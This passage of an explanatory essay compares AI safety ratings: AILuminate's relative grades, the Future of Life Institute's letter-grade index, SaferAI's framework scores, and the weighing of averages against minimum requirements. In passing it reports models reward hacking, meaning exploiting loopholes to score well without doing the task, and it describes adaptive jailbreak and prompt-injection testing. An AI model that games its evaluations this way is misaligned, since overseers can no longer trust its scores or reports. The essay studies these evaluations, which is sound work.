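| Poor | 3 times the reference rate or more |

MLCommons bases the reference rate on "accessible" systems, which have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It takes the two that score best and uses the worse of their scores.

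Excellent is therefore the only grade with a fixed pass mark, and the other four are relative. Ghosh and colleagues call that mark, 0.1%, the "current ideal". They set it beyond what any system had achieved, to encourage progress, and didn't derive it from a limit on harm. Under the relative grades, at least two small open models always get a Good or better, however unsafe they are. If every small open model gave violating answers to a fifth of the prompts, the best two would still get a Good.

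A system's grade can also fall without any change in the system. For example, a chatbot might have violations in 1.2% of its answers (144 of 12,000). At first, the two best small open models have violation rates of 2.0% and 2.5%, so the reference is 2.5%. Other developers then release three small open models with lower rates.

| New small open model | Two best rates | Reference | Chatbot's rate divided by the reference | Chatbot's grade |
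|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2.0% and 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.48 | Very Good |
| One with a rate of 0.9% | 0.9% and 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.60 | Good |
| One with a rate of 0.7% | 0.7% and 0.9% | 0.9% | 1.33 | Good |
| One with a rate of 0.6% | 0.6% and 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.71 | Fair |

The chatbot's answers haven't changed, so a school that chose it for its Very Good grade is as safe as before, but it could now choose a safer one. If the prompts stay the same, a new model changes the reference only by beating one of the current best two, so the reference can only fall. Ghosh and colleagues want the standard to rise in this way, much as the EU AI Act's "state of the art" does. A buyer therefore needs to know when a grade was given as well as the grade itself.

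As the reference falls, the fixed grade, Excellent, becomes easier to get relative to the others. Once the reference reaches 0.2%, half of it is 0.1%, the cutoff for Excellent, so every system that would have been Very Good is Excellent instead. If the reference falls below about 0.067%, the Good grade disappears too, and MLCommons would have to choose a new ideal.

Grader error also affects relative grades. The graders tend to flag too many answers. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less because the same bias affects the reference systems' results, but the bias only partly cancels in a ratio. If a system's true rate of harmful answers is 0.2% and the reference's is 1%, the ratio is 0.2, which is Very Good. If the graders also wrongly flag 1% of harmless answers, the measured rates are about 1.2% and 2%, and the ratio of 0.6 is only Good.

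### Which systems got which grade

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists grades for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. The top four were two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE. Two Mistral models were Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, so a grade applies to the whole system, not just the model. These systems are too old for the results to help anyone choose between current models.

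A system's relative grade can fall because another developer releases a better small model. Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count as accessible, and its Very Good grade means its rate was at most half the reference. The reference must therefore have come from a different small model with at least twice Gemma's rate. If one more developer had released a small open model as good as Gemma, the reference would have at least halved, and every other system's ratio would have at least doubled. A system in the middle of the Good range would have dropped to Fair or worse.

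In June 2026 MLCommons still used the same five grades. It had added results in French and a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack. In the draft, MLCommons doesn't name the models it tested.

This addition fills a large gap, because the main benchmark assumes a user with little or moderate knowledge who sends a single prompt. In an exploratory study for the project, the testing firm PRISM Eval used software that adapted its prompts to the target model, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A Good grade is therefore some evidence of how a chatbot treats ordinary users with bad intentions, but little evidence that it would resist a skilled attacker.

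### Letter grades from a panel

Other raters grade companies. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to seven experts.

Some indicators are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company signed the EU code of practice or answered the institute's own survey. Others are matters of degree, such as how credible a company's plan is for controlling systems more capable than people. A few are both, such as whistleblowing policies, where the reviewers consider whether a policy is public and how good it is.

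Reviewers use their judgment, not a formula, to turn the indicators into grades. Each reviewer reads the evidence for the domains they know about, decides which indicators matter most, and gives each company a letter grade in each one. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averages the domain scores.

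According to the institute, the grading scales describe absolute standards, so in principle every company could get an A. But reviewers weigh the indicators differently, so one may give an A for work that another would grade lower. A company can't check for itself whether it has earned an A, whereas it could check whether it had met a limit of 0.1%.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Best domain | Worst domain |
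|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

Letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, and the index gives the company a C in its tables and a C+ in its text. OpenAI seems to have got worse since the previous edition, when it had a C+, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, gave it a C for a score of only 2.10.

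Anthropic's score rose only from 2.64 to 2.66 that year, even though the company dropped its commitment to stop if it lacked the required safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening such pledges, and that one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Presumably Anthropic made up for this in other areas, or the reviewers gave it little weight.

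The test also changed between editions. In 2026 the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. A company's score could fall because a new indicator covered something it had been doing for years.

### Scoring what companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 safety frameworks, documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management.

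Each criterion has a checklist, and many of the items are close to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept for each kind of danger. The raters then use the checklist to give a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework covers the subject. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing so.

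Companies can score 100% on narrow points, even though that score requires the "highest possible standard". Anthropic got 100% for saying how often it would repeat its evaluations, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power.

Overall, Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The study covers Anthropic's policy before version 3.0. Meta scored highest on defining its risk tolerance (another name for a risk threshold), with 22%.

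The most common problem was that companies defined how severe a harm would be without stating what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it gives no acceptable probability. xAI gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for losing control of a model. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical requirements for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

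The study therefore uses degrees to measure how well companies have written down their pass marks. It doesn't measure whether the pass marks are any good, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, so a company that announced it would accept 10,000 expected deaths a year could score very well on this part of the scorecard.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors. This makes it hard for a company to claim that it can't do better. In risk governance, copying would bring a company to 75%, against a median of 20%, so most companies haven't adopted practices that already exist. In risk analysis, it would bring a company to only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry has worked out how to do this well.

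In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a coarser rubric for the same kind of document. It has seven criteria, such as robustness and transparency, and 21 indicators that explain them. Raters grade each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard), so all the grades are matters of degree. Stelling and colleagues object that companies can't tell from a word like "robustness" what they should do. Their narrower criteria are easier to act on, but a document that has every required part and wouldn't work can more easily score well on them, whereas an expert using a broad rubric could give it an F.

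AI Lab Watch looked at a wider range of safety work, including published research. In it, Zach Stein-Perlman gave each company a weighted percentage, so a full score meant doing everything on his list. How much a piece of research helps is a matter of degree, even though whether a company published it is a yes-or-no question.

AI Lab Watch scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21% and DeepMind at 20%, because they counted only the promises in each company's framework, and Meta's were firmer. Both results can be right, but seen alone, each gives a very different impression of Meta.

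Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. By July 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's ranking, so its old score of 5% may no longer be fair.

### Averages and minimum requirements

All of these company ratings produce a total by averaging, except the 2024 rubric, which left the criteria separate. A weighted average lets a company make up for failure in one area with strength in another, which a rule that it must pass every area would prevent. Switching between the two methods can reverse the order of two companies, as with the hypothetical Alder and Birch.

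| Area | Weight | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 30% | 90 | 65 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 30% | 85 | 60 |
| Security of model weights | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| Governance | 20% | 90 | 65 |
| Weighted average | | 74.5 | 62.5 |
| At least 50 in every area | | Fails | Passes |

Alder's average is 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 74.5, and Birch's, calculated the same way, is 62.5. Alder has the higher average but fails the second rule because of its poor security. Birch would have the higher average if the weight on security rose above about 38% and the other weights shrank in proportion.

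Anyone worried about theft would naturally trust Birch more, and with good reason. A thief who takes Alder's weights can run the model without its safeguards, so Alder's 85 for safeguards doesn't make up for its 20 for security. Averaging is reasonable for other areas, which can compensate for one another. For example, a good monitor can partly make up for a model that refuses too few requests.

Requiring a pass in every area can fail a company that is good enough in all of them. Suppose there are ten areas and such a company has a 95% chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60% of the time. The rule also gives no credit for progress below the mark. If Alder raised its security score from 20 to 45, it would still fail.

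The reversal happens with real scores too. In the SaferAI study, the four parts of the assessment count equally. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49%, and OpenAI scored 32, 28, 38 and 35%, so Anthropic's average is one point higher. If passing required at least 25% in every part, only OpenAI among the 12 companies would pass.

The Future of Life Institute's index gives information sharing the same weight as existential safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future systems. Anthropic's B+ in information sharing therefore helps offset its D+ in existential safety. If companies needed at least a D in every domain, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass, and no company would pass if the minimum were a C.

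AILuminate's overall grade has the same weakness because it counts all violations together. Suppose the 12,000 prompts are spread evenly over the 12 hazards, and a chatbot gives violating answers to 100 of the 1,000 weapons prompts and to none of the others. Its overall violation rate is 0.83%, which earns a Very Good if the reference rate is 2%. Ghosh and colleagues also publish a grade for each hazard, and this chatbot would get a Poor for weapons if the reference rate for that hazard were 1%. But they designed the overall grade for people without technical knowledge who decide whether to buy or release a system, and those people may well not look at the hazard grades.

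A sensible compromise is to set minimums for the dangers that good scores elsewhere cannot offset, and to average the scores for the rest. Raters would then have to defend each minimum, which is harder than defending a weight because a company can fail by missing a minimum.

Raters can also leave the results separate. The testing firm Gray Swan does this in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Buyers can look up the danger that matters for their use, but they still have to decide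 whether even the top-ranked model's 2.3% is low enough for an agent that can, say, change the payroll.

### How the raters answer their critics

A common complaint is that tests become less informative as scores approach the maximum. Some of the institute's reviewers thought that good results on safety benchmarks showed little more than "basic functionality", and pointed out that companies with good results also faced lawsuits over users' deaths. In response, the institute treats the benchmarks as a minimum standard and adds evidence from real incidents.

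AILuminate's moving reference solves part of the problem, since systems can't all become Very Good just because they have all improved, but it does little to reduce errors due to chance. On 12,000 prompts, the limit for Excellent is 12 violations, and a system with 15 isn't clearly worse than one with 12. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, the limit is one violation, and a system whose true rate was three times the limit would still get an Excellent about one time in five. As violations become rarer, raters need more prompts or harder ones.

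Companies may also try to raise their scores without making their systems safer. Ghosh and colleagues keep the official prompts secret, along with the rule for combining the graders' verdicts, so that developers can't use them to get a perfect score. This makes cheating harder, but outsiders can't check the rule.

Raters can't keep their criteria secret, because they want companies to follow them. Stelling and colleagues admit that a company might make strong promises mainly for its reputation. Their example is xAI, which promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its test results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity, and the final framework, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out.

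Stelling and colleagues hope the law will help. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law encourages vague promises when used alone, and nobody enforces the promises that a rating encourages. The two may work better together, since a vague framework gets a low score and a company can be fined for breaking a specific one.

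The most serious objection is probably that raters depend on what companies disclose. Anthropic grades its own work on its Roadmap, whereas outside raters are grading someone else's work and see much less of it. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely publish this information. A real company with Alder's weakness could therefore get a good grade without anyone noticing the weakness. The institute chose indicators with public evidence, and it acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its panel wants external verification, which would require the kind of access that auditors get for a certificate.

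Stelling and colleagues defend relying on public documents because they chose practices that they think companies ought to make public. A low score therefore means that the framework, read at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair way to judge a public commitment but a poor way to estimate how dangerous a company is, since careful companies may write little down.

Mistral, which came last in the index, told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that it had contacted Mistral many times and got no answer to its survey. The lack of an answer explains some of the missing evidence but doesn't address Mistral's objection. For example, one indicator covers whether a company stops people from removing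 safeguards by further training, which is much harder once they have their own copy of the model. But if anyone can remove the safeguards, the company deserves a low grade on that indicator. Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which a company can do even if it releases open models.

The five companies that answered the survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Answering may have raised their grades by giving reviewers more to credit, or companies with better practices may have been more willing to answer. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

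Finally, an average hides disagreement among experts. If three reviewers give a company a B+, a C and a D-, its average is 2.0, the same as for a company with three Cs. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell these cases apart. Its reviewers did disagree about companies with little public evidence on whistleblowing. Some found nothing to assess, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation.

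The institute accepts that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. SaferAI's raters, by contrast, reviewed one another's scores and published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly where. The institute could get some of the same benefit by publishing the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers. Readers could then judge whether the 0.02-point gap between OpenAI's score and a C+ is meaningful.
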